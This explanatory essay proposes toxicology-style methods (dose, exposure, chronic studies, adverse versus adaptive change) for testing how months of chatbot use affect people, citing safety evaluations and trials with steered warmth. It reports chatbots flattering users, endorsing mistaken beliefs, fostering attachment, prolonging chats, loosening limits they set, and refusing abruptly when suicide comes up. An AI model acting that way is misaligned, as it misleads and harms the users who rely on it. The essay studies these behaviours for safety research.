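# Testing chatbots for the effects of long-term use with methods from toxicology

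## What a single-session safety test leaves out

Before developers release a new chatbot model, they test whether it gives harmful answers. Most of these tests cover one answer or one short conversation. But many people talk to the same chatbot every day for months about work, illness, and quarrels with their families, and these tests do not measure how that affects them.

Toxicologists have long run separate studies for single and repeated doses, because a chemical that does nothing visible to a rat in one dose may damage its liver over three months. Applying their methods to chatbots is so far only a proposal. There appears to be no established standard for testing how months of conversation affect a person. There is a well-developed routine for testing chatbots' answers, but only a few trials appear to have followed people for some weeks.

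### How the usual test works

Researchers write or collect messages that a user might send. The model answers each one, and a judge (usually another language model with written instructions) marks the answer as acceptable or not. The score is the share of acceptable answers.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, runs single-message tests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document that accompanies the model, it gave a harmless answer to 99.3% of single messages about suicide and self-harm that posed a potential risk. Anthropic also runs longer tests, in which a second model plays the user from a script by the company's policy experts. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, 60% of conversations passed, plus or minus 14 points. With the standing instructions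 that Anthropic adds on its consumer website, 94% passed. The single-message and conversation scores are not directly comparable, because one counts messages and the other counts whole conversations against a different rubric. Still, a model with a nearly perfect score on single messages can fail many longer conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations in which typically no single message reveals the user's harmful intent. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses risks that appear only across separate conversations. The company now gives ChatGPT short notes on earlier warning signs and reports 39% better performance on suicide and self-harm cases in tests that spanned several conversations.

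These are real improvements, but they still test only the model's answers. OpenAI's "emotional reliance" test uses a grading model to check whether answers contain content that the company's policies on unhealthy attachment disallow. Despite its name, the test does not measure whether users become attached. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark by Huang, Zhu and colleagues, checks replies to 969 opening messages for flattery, invented feelings, attempts to prolong the chat and similar faults. The researchers present a violation as behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not as demonstrated harm to anyone, and they put long-term interaction outside the benchmark's scope.

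A single-session test can miss harm that builds up over many conversations, as an invented case shows. Martin has moved to a new city where he knows nobody. When a colleague invites him to dinner, he feels tired and shy and asks a chatbot whether it would be rude to decline. The chatbot answers that resting is fine and that he could propose another evening. Any sensible judge would pass that answer. Martin stays in, feels relieved, and asks again the following week. Over four months he gets about forty similar answers, each as kind and reasonable as the first, and by then the invitations have stopped.

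A reviewer who read the chatbot's forty answers to Martin would not find a bad one. A friend would probably have said something around the fifth time he turned down dinner, because a friend would have kept count. A chatbot with memory could perhaps learn to do the same, and a test across conversations could check whether it does. But that test would not show whether Martin is lonelier than he was in the first week, or whether he would have turned down the dinners without the chatbot.

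A pass also does not carry over to months of use because more messages bring more chances of a harmful answer. If each of 100 risky messages had an independent 99.3% chance of a harmless answer, the chance of getting 100 harmless answers would be about 50%. This calculation is only illustrative, because real failures cluster and test messages are not a sample of ordinary use. Frequent users would then get harmful answers more often, although Martin never gets one.

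### Harms that no single answer contains

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "interaction harms" for problems like Martin's, which develop through repeated interaction. They include over-reliance, manipulation and inappropriate one-sided relationships. The paper describes two kinds of behaviour behind these harms that a test of single answers misses. Compositional behaviour consists of replies that each look benign but do damage through repetition. Emergent behaviour appears only after several turns, as when a model begins to talk about its feelings late in a conversation. A longer test conversation can catch emergent behaviour, but testing for compositional behaviour requires someone to decide how many harmless replies are too many.

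Ibrahim and colleagues make two further criticisms. First, standard test sets assume that all users are alike, although people differ in age, expertise and state of mind, and models adapt their answers to the person they seem to be talking to. Second, the tests measure a model's outputs, although the harm lies in their effect on people. A grader can tell from a reply whether it contains manipulative language, but not whether that language influenced anyone. The second problem is more serious for long-term use because a longer test would still measure only outputs.

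Once experiments with people have tied a chatbot behaviour to an effect, a test of the chatbot's outputs can check for that behaviour and stand in for the experiment. But there is little such human evidence for most effects of long-term use. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue about both training and testing that a model can look well aligned under common evaluations and still do harm through small nudges that add up. They rely partly on press accounts of users who gradually became delusional over days or weeks. These accounts make the worry reasonable, but they cannot establish how often this happens or what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

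In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (October 2026), Li, Jiang and Liu define "trajectory neglect" as the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use, when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. They argue that finding no unacceptable answer in a sample does not show that a system is safe for sustained use. This applies even to a sample of long conversations, they argue, if the judge labels only the final answer.

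The paper compares chatbot use with social media, where every post in a feed may be permissible while the feed as a whole stays persistently narrow. It offers the comparison as a guide to what researchers should measure, and states that it does not prove repeated chatbot use harmful. Repetition is also how people learn and get support, so a change in the user is not in itself an injury, and anyone who claims a harm must first specify an adverse outcome. This caution makes the thesis hard to dispute, but the thesis only identifies missing evidence. A developer who accepts it fully still does not know whether anything is wrong with the product.

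Li and colleagues caution that if someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the isolation may be driving the use, or both may be true. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites two suicides that followed weeks or months of intensive use of companion chatbots, but explicitly does not claim that these incidents demonstrate the mechanism it proposes.

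Li and colleagues argue that the evidence required should depend on the role a chatbot is offered for, so a tool for one bounded task needs less evidence than a persistent personal adviser. This is their response to the objection that long studies are expensive and would delay useful products.

### One dose and many doses

Toxicologists distinguish hazard from exposure. Hazard is a substance's capacity to do harm, and exposure is a person's contact with it. A drum of poison behind a locked door is a serious hazard, but it harms no one because no one is exposed to it. The usual chatbot test is mostly a test for hazard, since it checks whether a model can produce a bad answer under given conditions. The score does not include exposure, which is how often people talk to the model, for how long, and over how many months.

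Toxicologists classify studies by length of exposure, using terms that follow the guidelines of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose test methods many countries accept. *Acute, Sub-Acute and Chronic Toxicity As per OECD Guidelines* (2023), a set of university notes, defines acute toxicity by mouth or skin as the adverse effects of a single dose, or of several doses within 24 hours. Subacute studies repeat the dose for 14 to 28 days, and chronic studies continue for a major part of the animal's life. Subchronic studies fall between subacute and chronic ones and last 90 days, which *Evaluate subacute and subchronic toxicity using OECD tests*, a guide from the testing laboratory YesWeLab, equates with about a tenth of a rodent's lifespan.

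For example, the metal cadmium occurs in traces in rice, shellfish and tobacco smoke, and the amount in one meal has no effect a doctor could detect. But the kidneys remove it so slowly that half of what they hold may remain after ten years or more. A small daily intake therefore builds up over decades, and at high enough levels it damages the kidney's tubules, which return useful substances from the forming urine to the blood. Checking each meal separately would not reveal this harm, just as checking each of the forty answers in Martin's case would not turn up a bad one.

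A longer study may still be too short. YesWeLab lists tubular damage and thyroid disturbance among the effects that may not appear within 28 days. The US Environmental Protection Agency warns in its rules for the 90-day (subchronic) oral test that the test cannot detect effects that take a long time to develop, such as cancer.

Chatbot trials are still short by toxicology's standards. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes five controlled trials of repeated chatbot use. Four ran for three or four weeks and one ran for twelve, so most are subacute if judged by number of days. But they cover a much smaller share of a human life than a subacute study covers of a rodent's. If 90 days is a tenth of a rodent's life, 28 days is about 3%, and 3% of an eighty-year human life is nearly two and a half years. Nobody knows whether share of life is the right measure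 for conversations. Since people may use a chatbot for years, it makes more sense to define chronic exposure as repeated use over a large part of that period, which is far longer than a four-week trial.

### Three questions that look alike

Reports about "long-term" chatbot use often treat three separate questions as one: whether the model gets worse during a long conversation, whether the person changes over repeated use, and whether the effect of one conversation lasts.

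Researchers can study the model's behaviour without recruiting participants. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed three models through 100 turns after instructing them to be cold or sarcastic. Models told to be cold became warmer and more human-like, and those told to be sarcastic became less harsh. A developer who relies on such an instruction to keep users at a distance should expect its effect to weaken. Anthropic's reviewers also found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Huang and colleagues compared opening replies with later ones in 229 real conversations of two to five turns. All 15 models that they tested both ways broke at least one rule in a larger share of conversations than of opening replies, partly because a conversation offers more chances to break one. However, the two tests ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation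 of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order), which supports using short tests at least for choosing between models.

A single-session test doesn't show whether users change over time. Martin's chatbot behaved the same in the first week and the sixteenth, but his life changed. A model could also deteriorate badly after eighty turns without affecting many users, because hardly anyone talks to it for that long. Counting turns is also a poor substitute for measuring time. Mitchell and colleagues compare a user who raises signs of depression ten times in one conversation with a user who does so once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text is similar, but the first pattern may reflect curiosity and the second may point to a worsening condition.

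The persistence of a single conversation's effect is the easiest of the three to mistake for a cumulative effect. If someone talks to a chatbot once, changes an opinion, and still holds the new opinion a month later, that is a lasting acute effect, because there was only one exposure. A cumulative effect is the part of an outcome that comes from earlier exposures and not from the latest one, and a study needs the right groups to isolate it. In the following invented example, researchers measure reliance on the chatbot on the evening of day 28, on a scale from 0 to 100.

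| Conversations | Average reliance on day 28 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| One, on day 1 | 22 |
| One, on day 28 | 25 |
| One every day for 28 days | 33 |

A single conversation on the day of testing adds 5 points, which is the acute effect. Four weeks after a single conversation, 2 points remain. Daily users score 8 points higher than people whose only conversation was on day 28. Both groups have just talked to the chatbot, so the 8 points come from the daily users' earlier conversations, assuming that the latest conversation affects experienced users and newcomers equally. A study that compared only daily users with people who had no conversations would find a difference of 13 points, and could easily report all of it as the result of a month's use.

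### What randomisation and a control group do

The subtractions work only if the groups were alike to begin with. If people had chosen their own groups, the daily users would have been those who wanted daily company, and they might have scored 33 without any chatbot. Randomisation prevents this by having a computer assign people to groups by chance. On average, the groups are then alike in age, temperament, loneliness and everything nobody thought to measure. Chance can still leave sizeable differences between groups of twenty people, but it rarely does between groups of a thousand. Statistical methods estimate how large a difference chance alone could plausibly produce.

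The control group, here the people with no conversations, shows what would have happened without the chatbot. People often volunteer for a study of loneliness at a low point, and many of them would feel better four weeks later whatever they did. Without a control group, researchers would attribute that improvement to the chatbot, or blame it for the effects of exams if the study overlapped with students' exam period. The choice of control also determines what the study measures. Comparing a warm chatbot with a cool one measures the effect of warmth, but not whether either is better than no chatbot.

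Randomisation keeps a comparison fair only while the groups stay intact. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people drop out of long trials, and that those who remain may behave differently because they know researchers are logging their conversations. If the loneliest participants leave the daily group in the second week, the groups are no longer comparable. Randomisation also supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers assigned. Li and colleagues give the example of a four-week trial that randomised the type of chatbot and conversation but let participants decide how much to use it. The heavier users fared worse, but the trial cannot establish whether the extra use was the reason.

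## Defining the dose and the harm

Researchers have to define heavy use and harm before they can test whether heavy users of a chatbot fare worse. Toxicologists can state a dose in milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight, but conversation has no such unit, so researchers have to choose what to count.

### What to count

Two hypothetical users, Ruth and Daniel, each spend 60 minutes a day with the same chatbot. Ruth runs a small business and opens the chatbot twenty times a day for about three minutes each time, mostly to fix spreadsheet formulas and shorten emails. Daniel opens it once, at eleven at night, and talks about his divorce until midnight.

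| Measure, per day | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 60 | 60 |
| Sessions | 20 | 1 |
| Replies from the chatbot | 80 | 40 |
| Share of replies that try to build a personal bond | 5% | 60% |
| Number of such replies | 4 | 24 |
| Average strength of those replies, from 1 to 10 | 3 | 7 |

Ruth and Daniel get the same daily dose if it is measured in minutes. Ruth gets twice as much as Daniel if it is measured in replies, and twenty times as much if it is measured in sessions. But anyone who worries about chatbots forming personal bonds with their users would count the replies that build such bonds, and Daniel gets six times as many of those. The number of days also matters, because these daily figures would be the same whether he continued for a week or a year.

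*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) also points out that a similar frequency of use can accompany casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in how a person manages emotions.

It is safer to state intensity, session length, frequency and duration separately than to combine them into one number. Daniel's dose is then 60% of replies at an average strength of 7, in one 60-minute session a day, for however many days the study lasts. Multiplying the number of replies by their strength would give 12 for Ruth (4 replies at strength 3) and 168 for Daniel (24 at strength 7), making his dose fourteen times hers. This assumes that seven faintly warm replies have as much effect as one very warm one. Haber's rule, an old rule of thumb for poisonous gases, makes a similar assumption. It multiplies concentration by time,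 so that one hour at ten units does the same harm as ten hours at one unit. The rule works for some gases over a limited range but fails where the body clears a low concentration as fast as it arrives, and nobody has shown that it works for conversations.

Minutes of use are easy to log, but measuring the share of replies with a given trait requires judging every reply. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors built at Microsoft to do this for eight behaviours. Four are claims by the model to have consciousness, human experience, a body or emotions. The others are telling users that their companionship meets the model's needs, presenting the model as a substitute for people, promising to agree whatever happens, and helping to invade someone else's privacy. In the most accurate version, a classifier that takes little compute picks out suspicious replies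 and a language model judges only those. Averaged over the eight behaviours, 86% of the system's flags were correct and it caught 76% of the instances in a test set labelled by a human annotator.

So a dose measured this way has a sizeable error, and the error differs between traits, with all the versions doing worst on claims of emotion. The share also doesn't show how the replies are arranged. When Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors on DelusionEval, a set of longer conversations for research on delusions, the flags clustered within replies and carried over from one turn to the next far more than expected by chance. Twenty-four bonding replies give the same share whether they come in a row or are scattered over an evening, but the effect may differ.

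### External and internal dose

Toxicologists distinguish the external dose, which is what a person swallows, breathes in or touches, from the internal dose, which is what reaches the blood or the organ at risk. A young child absorbs a much larger fraction of swallowed lead than an adult does, so the two can swallow the same amount and end up with quite different amounts in the blood. Doctors therefore assess the risk with a blood test.

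For a chatbot, the external dose is the text on the screen. The internal dose would be the part that reaches the user, which depends on things like how closely they read the replies, how warm the replies seem to them and how far they believe them. Researchers can't measure this with a blood test, as they can for many chemicals, but they can ask users about it or observe their behavior.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the external dose of personalisation can differ from what users perceive. In this trial, some participants talked to a model that kept summaries of their earlier conversations, and others to a model with no memory. When participants rated whether the model seemed to remember them on a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without. But among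 participants whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking model (one that shows human-like cues and acts to build a personal bond) rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a colder one. Their external dose of personalisation was zero, but warmth alone was enough to make some of them feel remembered.

Measuring only the internal dose creates two problems. First, researchers can assign the text at random, but not how warm it feels. If they regroup participants by how warm they found the chatbot, they lose the benefit of randomisation, because lonely people may find the same words warmer. Second, the internal dose of a conversation is hard to distinguish from its effect. Lead in a child's blood can be measured separately from the child's lower test score, but "I felt understood" could count as either dose or effect. Researchers have to decide which it is before the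 study begins, or they may end up using a feeling to explain itself.

### An adjustable dose

Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth by changing the model's internal processing. Instructing the chatbot to be warm or cold is simpler, but such instructions lose their effect over a long conversation, as in the 100-turn experiment described earlier, and a user can ask for a different style.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and passes them through a stack of layers that alter them step by step before the model produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, of the same length, that researchers add to the activations at one layer. If h is the original list and v is the steering vector, the model continues its work with

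h′ = h + λv

where λ, the steering multiplier, sets the dose. At λ = +1 the model gets one full copy of the vector, at λ = −1 the researchers subtract one copy, and at λ = 0 the model behaves as it normally does.

To find v, the researchers had three language models write test conversations on many subjects, each with one answer that seeks a relationship with the user and one that avoids it. An automatic grader threw out the weaker cases. Splitting the longer conversations at every turn left about 16,000 pairs of answers. A training procedure then adjusted v, while the model itself stayed unchanged, so as to make this quantity small:

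−log σ( dβ [Δ(seeking) − Δ(avoiding)] )

Δ is the change in the log-probability of an answer when the procedure adds d times v to the activations. The number d is randomly +1 or −1, β (0.1 here) controls how far the vector may pull the model from its usual behaviour, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the relationship-seeking answer gains probability over the avoiding one when d is +1, and as the avoiding answer gains when d is −1, so the same vector works in both directions.

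The researchers tried different layers of two models and chose layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, where the vector changed the trait steeply and did little damage to coherence. Llama is an open-weight model from Meta, so anyone can download it and access its activations. This access allowed precise control, but the test was somewhat less realistic because the model is far smaller than the leading ones.

The trials set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At λ = 0, Llama still has whatever friendliness its developers gave it, so this setting is not a zero dose, unlike the chemical-free food that control rats get in a feeding study. For the same reason, λ = 1 is not twice the dose of λ = 0.5, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

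#### Checking the dose

Toxicologists check that the feed contains the concentration on the label. Kirk and colleagues ran a similar check in a calibration study with 297 people. Each participant read three prepared conversations, from models with relationship-seeking set below zero, at zero and above zero, and then chatted live with a model at a random setting between −1.5 and +1.5. Afterwards they rated the model from 0 to 100 on six scales for relationship-seeking, such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and three for coherence. They also ranked sets of answers from most to least relationship-seeking.

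Ratings of relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ between −1 and +1, while coherence showed no significant linear trend. The researchers left ±1.5 out of the trials after they saw signs that quality suffered at those settings. If the later results show attachment rising with λ and then falling, uneven dosing and incoherent output at high settings are therefore unlikely explanations.

They also compared steering with ordinary instructions. On a ten-point scale scored by another language model, one unit of λ raised relationship-seeking by 2.39 points. Equivalent steps in written instructions raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 0.78 in GPT-4o. They also simulated users who tried to change the style halfway through, for example by asking the model to act more like a tool. This shifted the scores of models under written instructions by 3.9 to 4.5 points, but the steered model's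 score by less than 0.25. Those figures are for λ = ±1.5, which is stronger than any setting in the trials, so users may be able to change the style more easily at a weaker setting such as 0.5.

Llama without steering complied with such requests about as easily as the models under written instructions did, so a participant at λ = 0 could have changed the dose by asking. For this reason, the trial's main comparison is between all the positive values of λ and all the negative ones. The comparison is sound, but it contrasts a warm model with a deliberately cold one, so it does not show the effect of moving from an ordinary chatbot to a warm one.

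The dose also contains what toxicologists would call an impurity, because steering changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. On most of twelve standard benchmarks, the steered model stayed within 2 to 5% of its normal performance as long as λ was between −1 and 1. But its average score for agreeing with users whether or not they were right rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. The gap must be smaller within the range that the trials used, but participants with a warmer model very probably also had a more agreeable one. If they became more attached, either the warmth or the agreement could be the reason.

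Warmth and flattery may be hard to separate. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) trained chatbots to sound warmer. Accuracy fell by as much as 30%, and the chatbots endorsed users' mistaken beliefs 40% more often. A better trial would vary the two traits independently, with some warm models that contradict people and some cool ones that flatter them.

#### Where ordinary chatbots fall

A dose–response study is more useful if its range of doses includes those people actually get. To estimate those doses, Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. The scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. The researchers then scored their own steered Llama in the same way to find which values of λ gave matching scores. The median 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28 (95% confidence interval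 0.22 to 0.39), which is inside the tested range and closer to the moderate setting of 0.5 than to the extreme.

This connects the trial to real-world conditions better than most laboratory studies do, but it covers only one part of the dose. The survey covered one reply per prompt, so it cannot show how warm a model gets by the fortieth message or how often people come back. Its data also end in 2025.

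### When a change is a harm

A trial with about 2,000 participants can detect a shift of a few points on a 100-point scale, but detecting a shift does not show that it harms anyone. Toxicologists have faced this problem for decades, because almost any substance changes something in the body.

Toxicologists call a change adverse if it impairs how an organism functions, grows, reproduces or copes with further stress. A change that merely adjusts the body to the exposure is adaptive. Rats that get phenobarbital, a sedative, grow larger livers because their liver cells make more of the enzymes that break the drug down. The liver's weight alone isn't enough to classify this growth. Toxicologists usually regard it as adaptive if the cells look healthy and the liver shrinks again after the drug stops, but if cells are dying, the growth is part of an adverse effect.

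Toxicologists also look for early markers, which are changes that precede and predict the outcome people care about. When cadmium begins to damage the kidney, small proteins appear in the urine long before the patient feels ill. But not every plausible marker is a good one. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats predicted death. The drugs did suppress them, but when a trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs.

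There seems to be no agreed way to sort the effects of chatbots in this way. The table below is an illustration, and several of its rows are open to dispute.

| Outcome | A change, but not clearly adverse | Adverse | Use in a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | A lift or dip that passes within hours | Low mood on most days for weeks | Weak early marker |
| Attachment | Missing the chatbot when a trial ends | Distress that disrupts work or sleep | Early marker |
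| Reliance | Asking for help with things one could do alone | Being unable to decide without it | Early marker |
| Loneliness | A lonely week | A lasting rise | Final outcome |
| Depression score | A change within the scale's usual variation | A lasting rise that a doctor would act on | Final outcome |
| Delusional belief | An odd idea that the person still doubts | A fixed false belief that guides what the person does | Final outcome |
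| Sleep | One late night | Regularly short or broken sleep | Early marker and harm |
| Time with others | Skipping a dull party | Losing friends | Early marker and harm |

Reliance on a chatbot, like an enlarged liver, can be an adjustment or a harm. Ruth relies on the chatbot for her formulas and would be annoyed to lose it, as she would be to lose her calculator. She has adjusted to having a useful tool. If Daniel can no longer answer a message from his ex-wife without asking the chatbot first, he has lost an ability. A questionnaire that adds up "I use it every day" and "I feel lost without it" could give both of them the same score. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of problem. Of the 119 articles it covers, 15 deal with handing over too much thinking to a chatbot and 36 with emotional or social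 dependence.

Diel and colleagues sort the harms in this literature into five groups. In toxicology's terms, three of these groups (psychiatric, relational and cognitive harms) are adverse effects on people. The other two are hazards. They cover faulty outputs, such as invented facts and sycophancy, and structural problems, such as weak privacy and missing regulation.

The size of a change matters as well as its kind. If loneliness rises by 2 points on average, everyone's score may have risen by 2 points, which hardly anyone would notice, or one person in 25 may have risen by 50 while the rest stayed the same. Researchers therefore need to decide, before they see the data, how large a change in one person counts as adverse, and then report both the average change and how many people had a change that large.

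### Is it bad to see a chatbot as a friend?

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated their chatbot each week on a 100-point scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend". They rated relationship-seeking models about 14 points closer to the friend end than relationship-avoiding ones, although the average participant still considered the chatbot more like a tool. This was among the largest effects in the trial, and it is not obvious which column of the table it belongs in.

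One can argue that it is adverse for Daniel to think of the chatbot as a friend. A friend has some loyalty to you and sometimes makes sacrifices for you. If Daniel sees the chatbot that way, he may tell it more than he should and trust its advice as he would trust advice from someone who cares about him. The work on warmth and accuracy suggests that the models that feel most like friends may also be the most likely to agree with his mistakes. The company can also change the chatbot overnight. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play function, users reported grief, anger and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) likens these reactions to withdrawal, though not to a diagnosable condition.

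The opposite answer is that the way a person sees a chatbot harms nobody. People talk to their dogs and mourn characters in novels, and doctors do not treat them for it. A person may know what a chatbot is and still find "friend" the closest word for its role. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% also felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. The survey cannot show that the chatbot helped, but it would be odd to count the support as harm. *What is Digital Attachment?*, a preprint, criticizes the debate for treating these bonds as either addictive pathology or harmless companionship, and proposes to study them as a category of their own.

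A safety test should probably record the shift as a change, not yet as a harm, and then check whether it predicts anything worse, such as fewer evenings with other people or a greater readiness to follow bad advice. If it does, the shift can serve as an early marker. This approach will not satisfy someone who thinks mistaking a product for a friend is bad in itself, and no trial can refute that view. Researchers who hold it should count the shift as adverse from the start and explain why.

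### Attachment and addiction

The words "attachment" and "addiction" suggest that the effects have already been sorted. In psychology, attachment means more than fondness: an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. Kirk and colleagues measured this suffering by asking people whether they agreed with the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The question is reasonable, but people can feel the same sadness when a television series ends, so agreement alone doesn't show attachment in the psychological sense.

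Dolan reports on a review in which a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo judged 12 studies against the strict definitions. The studies showed that people form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers found that involvement varied widely, with no single path from warm feelings to clinical disorder. They also criticised the field for treating very different technologies as if they were the same.

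This justifies careful wording but offers little reassurance. The reviewers did not aim for an exhaustive set of studies, had lost the records of their first database search, and covered literature only up to 2025. The twelve studies may have failed to prove addiction because it is absent or because they could not detect it. Other researchers use the term more readily. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating heavy chatbot use within a framework of behavioural addiction that could interact with a risk of psychosis in vulnerable people. Their paper is a viewpoint article, and *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) notes that no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots exists.

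Researchers can test for harm without an agreed diagnosis. Dolan describes problematic use as losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and real harm. Researchers can ask users about each of these directly. Some users do seem to lose control. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that many who tried to stop by willpower alone could not resist the urge to return. Because these people were describing their own trouble, their accounts show that the problem occurs but not how common it is. If a trial found that a warmer chatbot made losing control twice as common, its developer would have something to fix even if psychiatrists never agreed on a diagnosis.

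### What a transcript cannot show

A company usually has little besides its users' conversations. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint in *JMIR Mental Health*, argues that these are not enough to detect harm, because people can deteriorate while the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. They may use it compulsively, sleep badly, withdraw from others and attend to little else. The article compares looking only for dangerous outputs to offering help with drinking only to people who already have jaundice.

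The argument would hold even if every word were recorded, because people in very different states can write similar sentences. Someone who writes about a cosmic mission may be excited and rigid, or calm and half joking. Psychiatrists know from their own patients that those at greatest risk sometimes say the least, and that someone whose speech is hard to follow may not be a danger to anyone.

Morrin therefore wants researchers to ask people, after a short conversation, how certain they feel, whether they would still consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. The article also calls for researchers to find out how people sleep that night and what they do in the following days. For longer-term effects, it proposes that clinicians report suspected cases, that patients donate transcripts with consent, and that researchers link these to health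 records.

These markers are easy to collect, but a single one can mislead. Someone who reads good evidence that a vaccine is safe should become more certain of it. Rising certainty is more worrying when the person also stops considering counterevidence, and more so if they sleep three hours a night. It is still unknown how well any of these markers predicts a breakdown months later. They are sensible candidates, but irregular heartbeats after a heart attack also seemed a sensible marker for the risk of death, and some drugs that suppressed them increased deaths.

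Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft agree that harm depends on the user and may build up over many conversations, but they conclude that a company should monitor the model's behaviour because that is what it can see. They are careful to call the result a measure of risk. In toxicology's terms, it measures exposure. This is useful for monitoring millions of conversations, but like any test of outputs, it needs studies of people to show what the measurements mean.

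### Too little and too much

The best dose of a poison is usually none, but people can be harmed by too little of a nutrient as well as too much. People who get too little selenium, a trace element in nuts, fish and grain, can develop a disease of the heart muscle, and people who get too much lose their hair and nails. American guidelines recommend 55 micrograms a day for adults and set an upper limit of 400. A graph of harm against dose is therefore shaped like a U.

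The nutrient model may fit chatbots better, because people benefit from using them. A study that measures only harms can never provide a reason to recommend any use at all. Researchers who use this model have to measure benefits as carefully as harms and over the same period, including practical benefits such as a clearer understanding of a diagnosis or an hour saved at work.

The model could apply to the intensity of warmth as well as the amount of use. Morrin points out that a chatbot that abruptly refuses to continue when someone mentions suicide behaves like a therapist who walks out of the room. In psychotherapy, premature endings are associated with poorer outcomes, and on crisis lines an unplanned disconnection can interrupt help that was working. Developers therefore cannot assume that the coldest setting is the safest, although this evidence does not prove that a particular refusal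 does harm.

The model fits less well in one respect. Selenium is essential and no other element can replace it, whereas nobody falls ill for lack of a chatbot. People need company, advice and information, and a chatbot is one possible source among several. It may even be a poor but appealing source, more like a sweetener than a vitamin. In the four-week trial, relationship-seeking models were more appealing than cold ones but brought no discernible benefit to emotional or social health.

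The bottom of the U will also fall at different doses for different people. Someone who is housebound and speaks to nobody from Monday to Friday may gain from half an hour a day. For Martin, who was getting invitations to dinner, the same half hour may have replaced something better. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that outcomes depend not only on access to a chatbot but also on individual vulnerability and on whether people use it for practical or emotional purposes. If a trial mixes such people and reports one average, the gains of some can cancel the losses of others, and the chatbot will appear to have no effect.

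## How effects can build up, fade or arrive late

The timing of a measurement can also hide an effect. Suppose a late-night conversation with the chatbot leaves Daniel a little less inclined to phone his brother. If this effect wears off by morning, it doesn't build up from one night to the next, but if it takes a week to wear off, each new conversation adds to what is left of the earlier ones.

### Five time courses

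The table below uses invented numbers. One conversation raises a person's reliance on a chatbot by 10 points, and the person has one conversation a day. In the first row, the increase is gone by the next day, and in the other rows, half of it remains. With sensitisation, each conversation adds 10% more than the one before, and with habituation, 10% less. With delayed onset, the effect of each conversation appears a week late.

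| Points above the starting level, just after the conversation | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 5 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry-over | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Simple build-up | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
| Sensitisation | 10 | 16 | 26 | 43 |
| Habituation | 10 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Delayed onset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

With no carry-over, a graph of these scores is a flat line. With simple build-up, the curve climbs quickly and then levels off, because the more has built up, the more fades each day. With sensitisation, the curve gets steeper, much as some people barely react to their first bee sting but react violently to a later one. Habituation makes the curve rise and then fall, although slower habituation may only flatten the rise. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, the lift in mood from a relationship-seeking chatbot shrank over repeated sessions.

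A delayed effect is absent at first and appears later, sometimes after the exposure has ended. *Some Notes on the History of Haber's Law* (Witschi, 1999) reproduces data on cats that breathed phosgene, a gas used as a weapon in the First World War. One cat breathed it for two minutes, fell ill, and died nine days later.

Researchers who measured reliance only on day 10 could hardly tell habituation from no carry-over. Those who stopped on day 5 would miss the delayed effect completely. *Time-to-death approach to reveal chronic and cumulative toxicity of a fungicide* describes a real case in which the standard ten-day test did not reveal a product's harm to honeybees.

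One chatbot can also produce several of these curves at once. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports an 18-day field experiment with a "relational" chatbot persona. The persona increased the number of chat rounds by 16% in the first six days and by 48% in the last six. Over the same period, its effect on total session time shrank from 9.3% to 2.6%. A researcher who tracked only one of these outcomes would have been wrong about the other, so any question about whether people habituate to a chatbot should name the outcome.

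### What the system keeps and what the person keeps

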